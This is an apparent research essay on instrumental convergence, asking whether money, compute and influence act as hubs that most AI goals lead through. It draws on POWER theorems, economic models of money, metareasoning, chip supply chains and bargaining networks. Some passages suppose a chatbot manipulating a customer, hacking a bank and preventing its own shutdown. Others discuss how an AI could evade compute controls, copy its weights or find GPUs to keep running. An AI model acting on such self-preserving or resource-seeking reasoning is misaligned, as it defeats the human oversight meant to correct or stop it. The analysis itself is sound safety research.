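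This seemed wrong to ofer, at least for a very capable chatbot, which might manipulate the customer, gain control of resources and stop anyone from interfering. Turner replied that nothing is more capable than an optimal policy, and that optimal policies have no such tendency in this model. Nothing that happens to the customer or anyone else changes what the chatbot can write next. He thought ofer had switched without noticing from a model of the text to a model of the world.

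It turned out that ofer had meant a model of the world, in which a state specifies the position of every atom in an Earth-like environment and the chatbot's messages appear as if by magic. The reward is the amount of money the customer pays. Suppose the chatbot persuades the customer to start a process that hacks a bank and sends enormous payments to the company. If someone at the bank notices, they may shut the process down, so the chatbot has a reason to prevent the shutdown. The graph may still be a tree, since each sequence of messages could leave the atoms in a different arrangement.

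Turner answered that this concerns one reward function, while instrumental convergence concerns most of them. If every branch of the tree has the same structure, the same number of goals favour each message. Describing each state as a whole world instead of a piece of text doesn't add or remove any transitions between states.

He is right about the count, but the count can miss an important loss. In ofer's example, the bank can cost the chatbot trillions of dollars without taking away any of its options. The chatbot can still type just as freely, and every message still leads to a new state. But it has lost access to the states that its goal values, and a measure that averages over unrelated rewards for every state can't detect this.

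To deal with this, ofer suggested weighting goals by how likely we are to encounter an AI system with them, giving more weight to goals with short descriptions. Many of these goals, such as "maximize payments", ignore most of the history. Under such a goal, two paths that lead to the same payments effectively converge, even if the atoms end up in different places. Turner replied that POWER can use any such distribution, but he wasn't convinced that favouring simple goals would restore convergence, because many simple reward functions do depend on the agent's past actions. In ofer's view, simple reward functions are only a tiny fraction of all those that depend on past actions. This doesn't settle the disagreement, which is about how many simple reward functions depend on past actions, a proportion neither of them calculated.

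## Money as a hub

In the ten-outcome example, the hub is a single state, H, but money is a quantity, and many states can include the same amount of it. To test whether money acts as a hub, we have to compare states that differ only in how much money the agent has, and see whether the agent can reach more outcomes from the state with more money.

Someone with $100 can put $60 in a drawer and then do anything that someone with $40 could do. If an agent can ignore money it doesn't spend, an assumption economists call free disposal, it can do everything with more money that it could do with less, and sometimes other things too. The assumption fails if a fortune attracts thieves, as in the earlier example.

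### What an extra unit is worth

Suppose an agent buys one of six outcomes, priced at 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 units of money, and then stays in it forever. As before, rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so an agent that can afford b outcomes has a POWER of b/(b + 1), the average reward of the best of them.

| Money held | Outcomes the agent can afford | Expected best outcome | Gain over the row above | Gain per extra unit |
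|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 | – | – |
| 1 | 2 | 2/3 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 3 | 3/4 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 4 | 4 | 4/5 | 0.050 | 0.025 |
| 8 | 5 | 5/6 | 0.033 | 0.008 |
| 16 | 6 | 6/7 | 0.024 | 0.003 |

The first unit of money adds seven times as much as the last eight units together. The best outcome costs money under five goals in six, so most agents with no money can use some. But the most expensive outcome is best under only one goal in six, so an agent that already has 8 units usually gains nothing from another 8.

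Earning the money also takes time. If the agent starts with nothing and earns one unit per step, it saves up for the most expensive outcome only if that outcome is still the best after 16 steps of discounting. This is true for a share γ⁶⁵/6 of goals, which is 8.7% when γ = 0.99 and about 0.02% when γ = 0.9. The exponent is the sum of the extra steps the agent must wait for this outcome rather than each of the other five (16 + 15 + 14 + 12 + 8).

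Proposition 6.6 of Turner and colleagues applies to this example. Swapping the richer state with the poorer one turns every plan open to the poorer agent into a plan open to the richer agent, so the richer state has at least as much POWER under most permutations of any goal distribution. A proof of their conjecture about resources would need this pairing, but it's easy to find here only because the model has a single agent who buys only one thing.

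The results change for a goal that grows with quantity. Suppose an agent wants as many paperclips as possible, each costs one unit, and the reward is the number bought divided by 16. The first unit now adds only 0.0625, while the last eight add 0.5. This agent always prefers 16 units to 8, and so does one that wants as many stamps or bicycles as possible. The table assumes that goals are more like choosing a single item from a menu, where an item's price is unrelated to how much the agent likes it. So whether most agents would keep wanting more money depends heavily on which kind of goal they have.

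### Resources that unlock actions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares build free disposal into their model. Their universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every step the agent allocates resources among the regions, and what it can do in a region depends on the resources it puts there. An action may use up resources, preserve them or produce new ones. Unallocated resources carry over to the next step. Every strategy ends with a halt, which requires no resources, and the agent's utility is the sum of the values it assigns to the regions' final states.

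The main result, Theorem 2, is about a region whose final state makes no difference to the agent. Let u be the most value the agent can get from all the other regions without any resources from this one. If some cheap lunch in the region would supply the resources for a plan elsewhere that is worth more than u, without tying up anything the plan needs, then every optimal strategy extracts resources from the region. Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that does care about the region, provided that the plan's value exceeds u by more than the most the agent could gain or lose there.

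They illustrate this with a toy world called the Bit Universe, in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, destroying it for one unit of energy, or spend one unit to flip a bit. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose region h contains four bits that the agent doesn't care about, and the regions it does care about contain six 0s. If the agent leaves h alone, it has to burn three of the 0s to flip the other three, so it ends up with three 1s. If it burns all four bits in h, it can flip four of the 0s, then burn one of the remaining two to flip the last, ending up with five 1s. By Theorem 3, even if the agent preferred to leave h untouched, it would still take resources from h as long as that preference was worth less than two 1s.

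Caring about a region doesn't necessarily protect it in this world. If the agent wants 1s in h as well, it leaves at most one 0 there, because if there were two, it could burn one and flip the other. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that people living in h would be unlikely to get what they want in either case.

For a real resource, someone would have to establish that having more of it makes a better plan possible. Benson-Tilsen and Soares offer such evidence for energy, citing estimates that each square metre of land receives around 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and that the average square metre holds 10⁸ joules in biomass. They offer nothing comparable for money, which also suits the model less well because an agent can spend a coin only if a seller cooperates, whereas it can get energy from bits without anyone's consent. The model can include sellers, but only by assuming that the agent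 has some general way to predict how they will respond.

### Larger sets of lotteries

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, does without regions and resource rules. He represents an agent's situation as a finite tree of choices and chance events that ends in outcomes. Each strategy gives the agent a lottery, meaning a probability for every outcome, and he compares positions in the tree by the lotteries available from them. He defines several relations between positions, two of which are especially relevant to money:

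- **Inclusion:** every lottery available in the weaker position is also available in the stronger one, which offers at least one more.
- **Interiority:** the agent in the stronger position can take any lottery from the weaker one and shift its probabilities slightly in any direction.

Tarsney then considers an agent whose goals are drawn at random from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no region of possible goals, and gives zero probability to indifference among all outcomes. Under inclusion, the agent is more likely to choose the stronger position than the weaker one if it breaks ties at random. Under interiority, it chooses the stronger position with probability 1, because that position always lets it improve on its favourite lottery from the weaker one by shifting a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one.

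In the price example, a holding of 16 includes a holding of 8, but interiority fails. An agent with 8 units can already get any of five outcomes with certainty, so more money can't make those outcomes more likely. An agent offered a free choice between the two holdings strictly prefers 16 under one goal in six and is indifferent under the others, so it takes the larger holding 7/12 of the time, or about 58%.

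Interiority is more plausible when more money improves an agent's odds. Suppose a town is deciding whether to build a park, a library or a car park on a vacant site, and an agent can pay for a campaign for one of them. With a small fund, the plan it supports wins with probability 0.5 and each of the others with probability 0.25. With a large fund, the probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. If the agent values the park at 1, the library at 0.4 and the car park at 0, the small fund is worth 0.6 to it and the large fund 0.84. It would accept up to about a 29% risk of ending up with the car park to get the large fund instead of the small one. Every other agent that isn't indifferent among the plans also prefers the large fund and would accept some risk to get it.

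Tarsney suggests that money, energy and compute could increase an agent's power in the sense of interiority, since they raise its chance of success at whatever it attempts. But he calls this connection "a bit more tenuous" than the ones for survival and information, because it takes "quite a bit of idealization" to assume that resources help with every end. A single exception breaks the relation. If the library's supporters would resent a wealthy backer, and an agent with the large fund could therefore never raise the library's chances to 0.5, then the small fund offers a lottery that the large one doesn't. Tarsney also thinks that real options are rarely if ever related by inclusion or interiority, since nearly every choice closes off something. He proves that no ranking of the kind he is looking for can cover every pair of positions.

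### Why trade runs through one good

Economists have studied money as a hub in a different sense, using a graph whose points are goods and whose lines join goods that people can exchange directly. Under barter, each pair of goods needs its own market, so N goods need N(N − 1)/2 markets, or 45 for ten goods. If one of the ten is the medium of exchange, nine markets are enough, one for each of the others. A thousand goods need 499,500 markets under barter, but only 999 with a medium of exchange. In *Thick Market Externality and Concentration of 'Money'*, Starr and Spini (2022) trace this picture to the economist Léon Walras, who in 1874 imagined a marketplace with a signboard for every pair of goods.

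Fewer markets would be little help if trading became slow or confusing. In *Money as Minimal Complexity*, Dubey, Sahi and Shubik (2015) measured both problems for every way of connecting the goods that lets traders eventually turn any good into any other. The first measure is the most trades anyone needs to exchange one good for another. The second is the most market totals, such as the amount of wheat people are offering for salt, that a trader needs to know to work out an exchange rate.

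| Arrangement of ten goods | Trades needed | Totals to know |
|---|---|---|
| Star: every good trades only against money | 2 | 4 |
| Cycle: each good buys only the next one | 9 | 2 |
| Complete: every good trades against every other | 1 | 90 |

With more than three goods, every other arrangement does worse than one of these three on at least one measure and no better on the other. Dubey and colleagues prove that if traders give any weight to both measures, the star is the best arrangement once there are enough goods. If each measure gets at least 10% of the weight, 22 goods are enough. *Graphical Exchange Mechanisms*, a companion paper by Dubey, Sahi and Shubik (2015), shows that only the star keeps both measures bounded as the number of goods grows without limit.

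These results don't depend on what traders want or how much they own. They also don't show which good goes at the centre, or whether traders would ever arrive at a star on their own, since that requires someone willing to accept a good they have no use for.

Kiyotaki and Wright (1989), in *On Money as a Medium of Exchange*, explain why people might do this. Guerrieri, in *Money Search*, a set of lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, works through their model, which has three goods and three types of people who meet in random pairs:

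- Type 1 consumes only good 1 and produces good 2.
- Type 2 consumes only good 2 and produces good 3.
- Type 3 consumes only good 3 and produces good 1.

Everyone can store one unit at a time. Good 1 is the cheapest to store and good 3 the most expensive. If everyone holds what they have produced, no two people want each other's goods. But a type 2 person can swap good 3 for good 1 when they meet someone of type 3, and later trade good 1 to someone of type 1 for good 2. Good 1 then serves as money, because type 2 people accept it only to pass it on.

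Ease of resale can matter more than storage costs. Type 1 people can trade good 3 for good 1 more easily than they can trade good 2 for it, because everyone of type 3 wants good 3 and has good 1 to offer, while only half of type 2 people have good 1. Let u₁ be a type 1 person's net benefit from consuming a unit of good 1 and producing another unit of good 2. If storing good 3 costs at least γu₁/6 more per period than storing good 2, type 1 people keep good 2 and only good 1 serves as money. If the difference is less than about 0.138γu₁, they accept good 3 too, and both goods serve as money. Between these values, no steady equilibrium exists in which everyone of the same type follows the same fixed rule.

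Kiyotaki and Wright also add an object like a banknote, which costs nothing to store and which nobody can consume or use in production. If people expect others to refuse it, they refuse it themselves. If they expect everyone to accept it, they accept it in exchange for anything except the good they want to consume. Both patterns are equilibria with the same people, goods and storage costs. So a banknote can lead to every good or to none, depending only on what people expect, and a complete description of the state has to include those expectations.

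Starr and Spini emphasize the cost of trading more. Busy markets have a smaller gap between buying and selling prices, which attracts more trade and keeps the gap small. Governments can start this process for their own currency by accepting it for taxes and spending it on a large scale. This would explain why people use money even when barter would work. For example, University of California professors whose children study there could teach extra classes instead of paying tuition, but they pay in money.

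### A hub among goods and a hub among states

In the star arrangement, money is both a hub and a bottleneck among goods, because every exchange of one good for another goes through it. This doesn't make a large bank balance a hub or a bottleneck among states, because the graph of goods leaves out how much anyone has. A beggar and a millionaire in the same city face the same graph, in which money leads to everything, but the beggar can reach far fewer outcomes.

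Wealth can also be a hub without money. In the complete arrangement, no good serves as a medium of exchange, but someone with a barn full of wheat can swap it directly for any other good. Even where all trade goes through money, a person can get bread without it by baking it from their own flour, receiving it as a gift or stealing it. Money is a bottleneck for an outcome only if buying is the agent's only way to get it.

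A medium of exchange does shorten some paths in the state graph. The wheat owner who would need nine trades in the cycle needs at most two in the star. As the ten-outcome example showed, a few steps of delay can decide whether most goals lead through a hub, at least if the agent is impatient.

### Where buying stops working

Money can't buy some outcomes, at least not legally or without spoiling them. In most countries it is illegal to buy a kidney or a vote, and paying people to be friends tends to spoil the friendship. Suppose we add to the price example four outcomes that the agent can reach equally well with or without money. The share of goals that money helps with then falls from five in six to one in two, and having 16 units of money rather than none raises the expected best outcome by 0.076, compared with 0.357 before.

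Money can also make some outcomes harder to reach. Tarsney's example for power in general is "a quiet, carefree, private life", which people may have to give up if they pursue power in a world of competing agents. A lottery winner who wants to stay anonymous may have the same difficulty.

The price example assumes that prices stay the same however much the agent buys. This is reasonable for a shopper but less so for someone who wants a large part of the supply. In the star arrangement of Dubey and colleagues, the price of a good is the total money offered for it divided by the quantity for sale. Suppose other people offer 100 units of money for 100 sacks of rice. If an agent offers another 100, the price doubles and it gets 50 sacks. If it offers 300 it gets 75, and if it offers 900 it gets 90, but no finite sum buys all 100.

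An agent that wants as much rice as possible gets less rice for each extra dollar as its purchases push up the price, even though it values every extra unit of rice equally. Farmers may eventually respond to the higher price by growing more rice, but the supply of land in central London is fixed.

### Payments by AI agents

Buying also requires a way to pay. Banks usually have to check the identity of anyone who opens an account, and an AI system has no legal identity of its own. In 2026, AI agents can make purchases, but mostly with money that belongs to a person or a company.

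According to the law firm ENSafrica's article *When AI Picks Up The Tab* (2026), OpenAI announced ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026 in partnership with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. An agent can, for example, look for running shoes within a budget, choose a shop and prepare the order. The user then approves the purchase with a security check and pays with an existing card, and the agent doesn't see the card details. OpenAI initially offered the service to eligible ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States. It has indicated that users may later be able to approve purchases in advance, within limits on the amount, type of product or period.

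Businesses can already give agents somewhat more freedom. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) reports on a business account from the payments company Ant International that agents can use to move money under set permissions. A week earlier, PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) had argued against assuming that agents would need money of their own.

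Banks and lawmakers are still working out who is accountable for these payments. US lawmakers took up the matter in early September, and PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (2026) describes the problem as knowing who sent an agent and who takes responsibility for it. Zhuoqun Bian, the president of Ant Digital Technologies, gives a similar warning in Gordon's *'Know your agent'* (2026). Financial firms have spent decades on rules for knowing their customers, and Bian expects they will now have to know their customers' agents too.

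These arrangements give an agent permission to spend, which differs from having money. When the user has to approve each purchase, the approval is a bottleneck for everything the agent buys through the service, however much is in the user's account. A spending limit lets the agent buy things without asking each time, but the user can still set the terms. Free disposal may also fail, since an agent that spends only half of this week's grocery budget can't necessarily use the rest next week or spend it on computing time.

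The restriction has exceptions. Anyone with the right secret key can spend cryptocurrency, for example, and holding a key doesn't require identification. But an agent that pays this way can buy only from sellers who accept cryptocurrency, unless it finds a person or company to exchange it for ordinary money.

### Spending and hoarding

An agent usually has to give money up to benefit from it. Starr and Spini quote the economist Neil Wallace, who wrote that "fiat money is never wanted for its own sake". (Fiat money is money, such as a banknote, that has no use except in exchange.) In the price example, an agent that keeps its 16 units forever can get only the free outcome, which it could have had with no money. Corollary 6.14 of Turner and colleagues similarly implies that, for most permutations of its goal, a patient agent doesn't end up holding a fortune it never spends if it could stay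 in some other state.

The same is true in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, where utility depends only on the final states of the regions. Resources the agent still holds when it halts are therefore worth nothing to it.

A later model by Lagos and Wright, which Guerrieri also sets out, lets people hold any amount of money. During the day, they meet sellers of specialised goods at random, and at night they trade in a central market. A buyer with more money gets more from a seller, up to the point where the seller would mind the extra work more than the buyer would value the extra goods. Any money left over still lets the buyer work less at night for the same consumption. But unless money gains value fast enough to make up for people's impatience, they carry no more than they would spend on a purchase, and they spend it all when they meet a suitable seller.

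An agent may still have good reasons to save for a long time. It may not know what it will need, or its money may grow faster than it discounts the future. Suppose savings earn 5% per step, γ = 0.99, and the agent wants as many paperclips as possible at a fixed price. Waiting one more step multiplies the discounted value of its purchase by 1.05 × 0.99, or about 1.04, so it always does better to wait a little longer. But if it waits forever, it gets no paperclips, which is worse than buying them immediately. A known deadline removes this problem, because the agent can save until the last step when it can buy paperclips and then spend everything.

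## Compute as a hub

In the models of Turner and colleagues, an agent gains nothing by using compute to think, because POWER is defined for an agent that already follows the best policy. Suppose the ten-outcome example also had a data centre where the agent could stop and think for a step on its way to the hub, H. The agent already acts as if it knew the best outcome and how to reach it, so it would have nothing to work out there. If only the outcomes carry reward, stopping would only delay the agent, so it wouldn't be the better choice under any goal.

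Turner and colleagues mention a thought experiment by the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, in which an agent turns the planet into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics. Their theorems don't explain this behavior, because they are about optimal policies. If a proof exists, it is a string of symbols, and one of the agent's possible policies is to type that string. An optimal policy does so immediately, whereas Minsky's agent wants the computers because it doesn't know what to type.

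Compute can still be a hub for an optimal agent if some outcomes need it for something other than deciding what to do. Rendering a film, forecasting the weather and running a chatbot for thousands of customers all take computation, even for someone who knows exactly how to do them. If H is the state of having a cluster of chips and B1 to B9 are nine projects like these, a patient agent will go through H for 90% of its goals. But most goals may be more like studying abroad or opening a shop, which don't require a cluster.

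Compute can also be a hub because no real agent can work everything out. Russell and Subramanian point out in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that choosing an action takes computation and computation takes time, so perfectly rational agents exist only in trivial environments. A chess program may be certain to find the right move eventually but take 10⁵⁰ times too long. They propose a standard called bounded optimality, which a program meets if no other program would do better on the same hardware in the same environment. By this standard, extra compute doesn't hurt if it costs nothing, because a faster machine can run any program that a slower one can, pausing where necessary, much as an agent can leave spare money unspent.

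### When the agent can evaluate only some outcomes

Suppose an agent at H has enough compute to evaluate only k of the nine outcomes, and picks the best of those. With independent uniform rewards, its expected reward is k/(k + 1), which is 0.5 for one outcome, 0.75 for three and 0.9 for all nine. An agent that can evaluate three of the nine outcomes therefore does exactly as well, on average, as one that has only three to choose from. An agent that can evaluate only one does no better at H, on average, than at A.

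Compute also affects the share of goals that lead through H. If a patient agent at the start evaluates A and k of the nine outcomes behind H, and heads for the best of them, it goes through H for k/(k + 1) of goals. If k is 1, that is only half of goals, even though H still has arrows to all nine outcomes.

Turner and colleagues get similar figures for an agent that will almost certainly never find two of five outcomes, using a version of POWER based on the best policy the agent knows. With uniform rewards and a patient agent, POWER at the starting state is 0.5 while the agent acts at random, 0.75 once it knows how to reach the three easy outcomes, and about 0.83 once it knows how to reach all five. The agent stays in the same place, so its POWER rises only because it knows more. This counts as movement towards a hub only if the environment model includes what the agent has worked out as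 part of the state.

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, use a model of this kind, in which each state is a list of the results the agent has computed so far. At every step the agent can pay for another computation or stop and act. Their work builds on the theory of metareasoning, which is about choosing what to think about. Russell and Wefald developed it in work that includes *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). The value of a single computation x is

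VOC(x) = E[maxₐ U(a | b′)] − maxₐ U(a | b) − cost(x)

where U(a | b) is the expected utility of action a given the agent's present beliefs b, and b′ is what it will believe after the computation. The full definition, as *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives it, also allows for further computations that the agent may carry out afterwards. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the same idea to language models. In both papers, the agent should stop thinking and act once no computation has a positive value.

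At H, an agent that picks an outcome without evaluating any has an expected reward of 0.5. If it evaluates one first, it can keep that outcome when the reward is above 0.5 and otherwise take one of the others unseen. This raises its expected reward to 0.625, so the first evaluation adds 0.125, before accounting for the compute it uses. (The k/(k + 1) rule gives a slightly lower figure because under it the agent never takes an unseen outcome.) Once the agent has found an outcome with a reward of 0.8, another evaluation adds only 0.02 on average, again before accounting for compute, because the agent has a one-in-five chance of finding a better outcome, and the average improvement would be 0.1.

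| Cost of each evaluation | The agent stops when it finds a reward of | Evaluations on average | Expected reward minus costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (evaluates all nine) | 9 | 0.90 |
| 0.005 | 0.9 or more | 6.1 | 0.87 |
| 0.02 | 0.8 or more | 4.3 | 0.79 |
| 0.08 | 0.6 or more | 2.5 | 0.60 |
| Above 0.125 | (picks one unseen) | 0 | 0.50 |

Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy carries out, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the reward lost to each one. Perfect information is worth 0.4 to an agent at H, since it raises the expected reward from 0.5 to 0.9. If each evaluation reduces the reward by 0.08, the limit is five, and the agent makes about half that many.

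A single decision can still take far longer than average. In one example, an agent chooses between an option that succeeds half the time and another that succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time. It can simulate the second option any number of times, and each simulation slightly reduces its total reward. Successes and failures may keep cancelling out, so the agent can lose more reward to simulation than the decision was worth, although it eventually stops simulating with probability 1.

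How much compute a limited agent wants therefore depends on its goal. If all nine outcomes have rewards between 0.50 and 0.51, perfect information raises the expected reward by only 0.004, so the agent won't give up 0.02 to evaluate even one. But if there are millions of possible plans with widely varying rewards, extra compute keeps helping for a long time, with diminishing returns. Halving the gap between k/(k + 1) and 1 requires roughly doubling the number of evaluations.

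Tarsney counts cognitive enhancement among the ways an agent can gain power, but the agents in his model always choose the strategy with the highest expected utility, however hard it is to find. His proofs therefore don't cover the benefit of thinking faster or for longer. Most of the case for compute as a convergent goal depends on this benefit, so making that case mainly requires a theory of agents with limited ability to reason.

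### How compute differs from money

An agent that doesn't yet know what it will want can save money or keep chips, but it can't save computing time. If it leaves $1,000 in a drawer for a year, it still has $1,000, but if it rents a GPU (graphics processing unit, the type of chip that runs most AI systems) and leaves it idle for a year, the unused hours are gone.

Compute also depends on equipment with a physical location. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024), anyone who wants to use AI chips must have them or rent them, usually from a cloud provider. Whoever has the chips can exclude everyone else, if necessary by disconnecting the network or the power. Hackers can use someone else's chips for a while, but the owner can easily cut off their access after noticing them. Large clusters are also hard to hide. In 2024 they had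 tens of thousands of chips and drew up to dozens of megawatts, and most of the data centres that housed them were visible in satellite images.

An agent needs something to run before it can use compute. Sastry and colleagues list data, algorithms and skilled people as the other inputs to AI. An owner without any of these can do little with 10,000 GPUs except rent them out or sell them. A language model that can copy its own weights has an unusual advantage because it already has a program worth running.

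The amount of compute also matters, because some outcomes have a high threshold. Barnett (2026) says in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. Someone with a few GPUs who acquires a hundred more can run more copies of an existing model or serve more users, but is still far from able to train a frontier model. Having a few GPUs and having 10,000 are therefore different states that make different outcomes possible, while much of the range between them only allows more of the same.

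An owner can turn compute into money by renting it out or selling what it produces. Sastry and colleagues call compute the de facto "currency" of access to large language models, because many companies charge by the token, the unit of text that a model processes. But compute can be exchanged directly for far fewer things than dollars can. A grocer, for example, has no use for an hour on a GPU.

### When money doesn't buy compute

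Anyone with a credit card can rent a GPU, but large amounts of compute are harder to buy. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues reported that even companies with budgets of several billion dollars had to wait months or years for large orders. The compute used to train notable AI systems had been doubling about every six months, while performance per dollar doubled only every two years or more, so companies made up the difference by buying more chips.

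In *Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper on the AI supply chain, Akimitsu (2026) explains why paying more doesn't always help. A rise in an input's price raises a product's cost roughly in proportion to the input's share of that cost. Suppose gallium, a metal, makes up a thousandth of the cost of a chip. If its price rises tenfold and the manufacturer uses as much as before, the chip costs only 0.9% more. But without gallium, the manufacturer can't make the chip at any price. Akimitsu finds that the minerals in AI hardware are likewise a small part of its cost but essential, so the main danger is losing the supply. China, which produces about 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, began licensing exports in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024.

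Electricity is also in short supply, but no single company or country controls it. Akimitsu cites a 2024 study by Rand and colleagues, which found that a typical new generator in the United States waits about five years to connect to the grid, up from less than two years in 2008. Projects totalling around 2,600 gigawatts were in the queue. Data centres used 4.4% of US electricity in 2023, and one projection for 2028 is between 6.7% and 12%. Akimitsu concludes that access to electricity is becoming the deciding factor in who can build new data centres.

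A five-year wait can matter a lot even to a fairly patient agent. If each step in the ten-outcome example is a month and γ is 0.99, a 60-month detour through H is worthwhile for only 49% of goals. An agent that rents time in a data centre that already has power avoids this wait, but has to compete with others who want the same machines.

### Scarce stages and unavoidable states

People who study the chip industry use "bottleneck" for a stage of production with few suppliers, which isn't the same as an unavoidable state in a graph. A stage can have few suppliers without any agent having to pass through it. Someone who wants to run a chatbot needs some chips, for example, but doesn't need to deal with the company that makes chipmaking machines.

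Akimitsu measures scarcity with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the suppliers' squared market shares, multiplied by 10,000. A market with one supplier scores 10,000, and US agencies treat a market that scores above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

| Stage | Largest supplier or suppliers | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (one firm) | About 1,150 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (three firms together) | 1,410 |
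| High-bandwidth memory | About 57% (one firm) | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 100% (ASML) | About 10,000 |

Lithography machines print a chip's circuits, and advanced packaging joins its logic and memory into a working accelerator. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) finds no current alternative to TSMC's packaging at a comparable scale or yield. The figure for models is less reliable because it comes from a single service that routes requests to different providers.

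The index also depends on how we group suppliers, much as results about hubs depend on how we group states. Akimitsu counts the organizations that produce frontier models both by firm and by country. The index by firm has stayed near 500, while the index by country rose from about 3,000 in 2023 to about 5,500 in the first part of 2026, because nearly all of these firms are in the United States or China. The count by firm matters for an agent that one firm has refused, since there are plenty of others. The count by country matters more if a government can order all its firms to refuse.

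A scarce stage produces a bottleneck in the state graph if three conditions hold:

- The agent's outcome requires newly made chips, so that chips already in use won't do.
- No other supplier can do the work of that stage.
- Whoever controls the stage can recognize the agent, or anyone buying on its behalf, and refuse.

US export controls on advanced chips come close to meeting these conditions for Chinese companies that want to train frontier models. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls assume restricted buyers can't get equivalent compute from cloud services or by combining weaker chips, and that they include no way to prevent either. Smuggling is another way around the controls. Each of these routes makes the scarce stage less of a bottleneck for the buyer, though a longer or more expensive route may still deter many buyers.

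Barnett describes an international regime that would deliberately create such a bottleneck. Governments would ban training runs above a certain size, track new chips from the factory, and gather large clusters into data centres that they could monitor. Anyone doing a large training run would then have to use one of these data centres. This is feasible because chip production is concentrated in a few factories, so inspectors have few sites to watch. Covert factories can't currently produce frontier chips, according to *How to Catch a GPU*, but controls on factories would become less effective if the regime also had to cover less advanced chips.

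Better algorithms would weaken this bottleneck over time. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a training run takes 10,000 GPUs today, the same result would take ten GPUs after about six years at the slow rate, or less than two at the fast one, assuming the same chips and length of run. Techniques for spreading a run across many small clusters would give developers another way to avoid the monitored data centres.

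The regime would also do little to stop someone from running a dangerous model that already exists. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and Barnett argues that governments may be unable to verify that every copy of a model is gone. To contain such a model, they would have to monitor even the small clusters that could run it. Compute might therefore be a real bottleneck for an AI system trying to train a more capable successor, but a system trying only to keep running could look for a few GPUs almost anywhere.

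## Influence and institutional access

Influence is harder to place in a state graph than money or compute because it consists mostly of what other people would do if asked. A mayor can get a road repaired because the people who own the asphalt and drive the roller will follow her instructions. The number of outcomes her influence makes possible depends on what those people can do and are willing to do for her.

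### Well-connected people and well-connected states

In the graphs sociologists draw, points are people and lines are relationships, so a hub is a person with many contacts. The points in a state graph are states rather than people. As with money, measuring the value of contacts means comparing states that differ only in whom the agent knows.

Suppose outcomes B1 to B9 are nine careers, and an agent called Ana needs an introduction to enter any of them. If she knows one person in each career, she can reach all nine outcomes, but if she knows nine people who all work at the same law firm, she can reach only one, even though she has nine connections in her social network in both cases.

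A hub among people therefore produces a hub among states when the contacts can give the agent access to different outcomes and would do so whatever the agent wanted. That state is also a bottleneck only if the agent has no other way to reach those outcomes. If Ana could answer a job advertisement, her contacts would still be useful, but she wouldn't need them.

An agent can also leave spare money unspent more easily than it can ignore spare contacts. Contacts ask for favours, and an agent known to be one politician's friend may be unwelcome in another's office.

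### Central positions in bargaining

The most central person in a network does not always have the most power. In a long line of experiments cited in Bonacich's *Power and Centrality* (1987), people could communicate only along certain lines, and the most central person typically became the leader. But Cook, Emerson, Gillmore and Yamagishi (1983) got a different result when people had to bargain.

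In their networks, two people with a good connection could divide 24 points between them if they agreed on the split. Some other pairs could divide only 8. Each person could take part in only one negotiation per round. The good connections in the smallest network formed a line of five people:

F – E – D – E – F

D is the most central position by the usual measures. For example, it lies between four pairs of people, while each E lies between three. But the E positions made the most profit in the experiment. E received an average of 13.97 of the 24 points when dealing with D, which left D about 10, and 15.43 when dealing with F, which left F about 8.6.

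This is because every 24-point deal includes exactly one E. D and the two Fs compete for two Es, so in every round at least one of the three goes without a 24-point deal. Cook and colleagues also simulated bargaining in this network and three larger ones, each with D in the middle, three Es around it, and one or more Fs attached to each E. The more people compete for each E, the more E earns.

| People in the network | Ds and Fs competing for Es | Competitors per E | E's average profit from D | E's average profit from F |
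|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 for 3 | 1.33 | 15.21 | 16.97 |
| 5 | 3 for 2 | 1.50 | 16.96 | 17.94 |
| 10 | 7 for 3 | 2.33 | 18.60 | 19.22 |
| 13 | 10 for 3 | 3.33 | 19.34 | 20.00 |

Every 24-point deal in the five-person network must include an E, just as everyone travelling to the island town must cross one of its two bridges. Nobody needs D, because each F could still deal with its own E if D left.

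Bonacich proposed a measure that covers both the communication experiments and the bargaining ones:

c(α, β) = α(I − βR)⁻¹R1

R is a matrix with a 1 for each pair of connected people and 0 elsewhere, I is the identity matrix, and the final 1 stands for a column of ones. Each person's score is α times the number of their contacts, plus β times the sum of their contacts' scores. α only sets the scale. If β is 0, the measure just counts contacts. Powerful contacts raise a person's score if β is positive and lower it if β is negative. Bonacich argues that β should be negative for bargaining, because it is better to negotiate with people who have few alternatives.

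Solving the equations for the line of five gives scores in the proportions

D : E : F = 2 + 4β : 2 + 3β : 1 + 2β

With β = 0.4, the scores for D, E and F are 3.6, 3.2 and 1.8, so D ranks first. With β = −0.4, they are 0.4, 0.8 and 0.2, so E ranks first, as it did in the experiment. D also scores twice as high as F, which fits the finding that E earned less from D than from F. Cook and colleagues had expected D and F to be equally weak.

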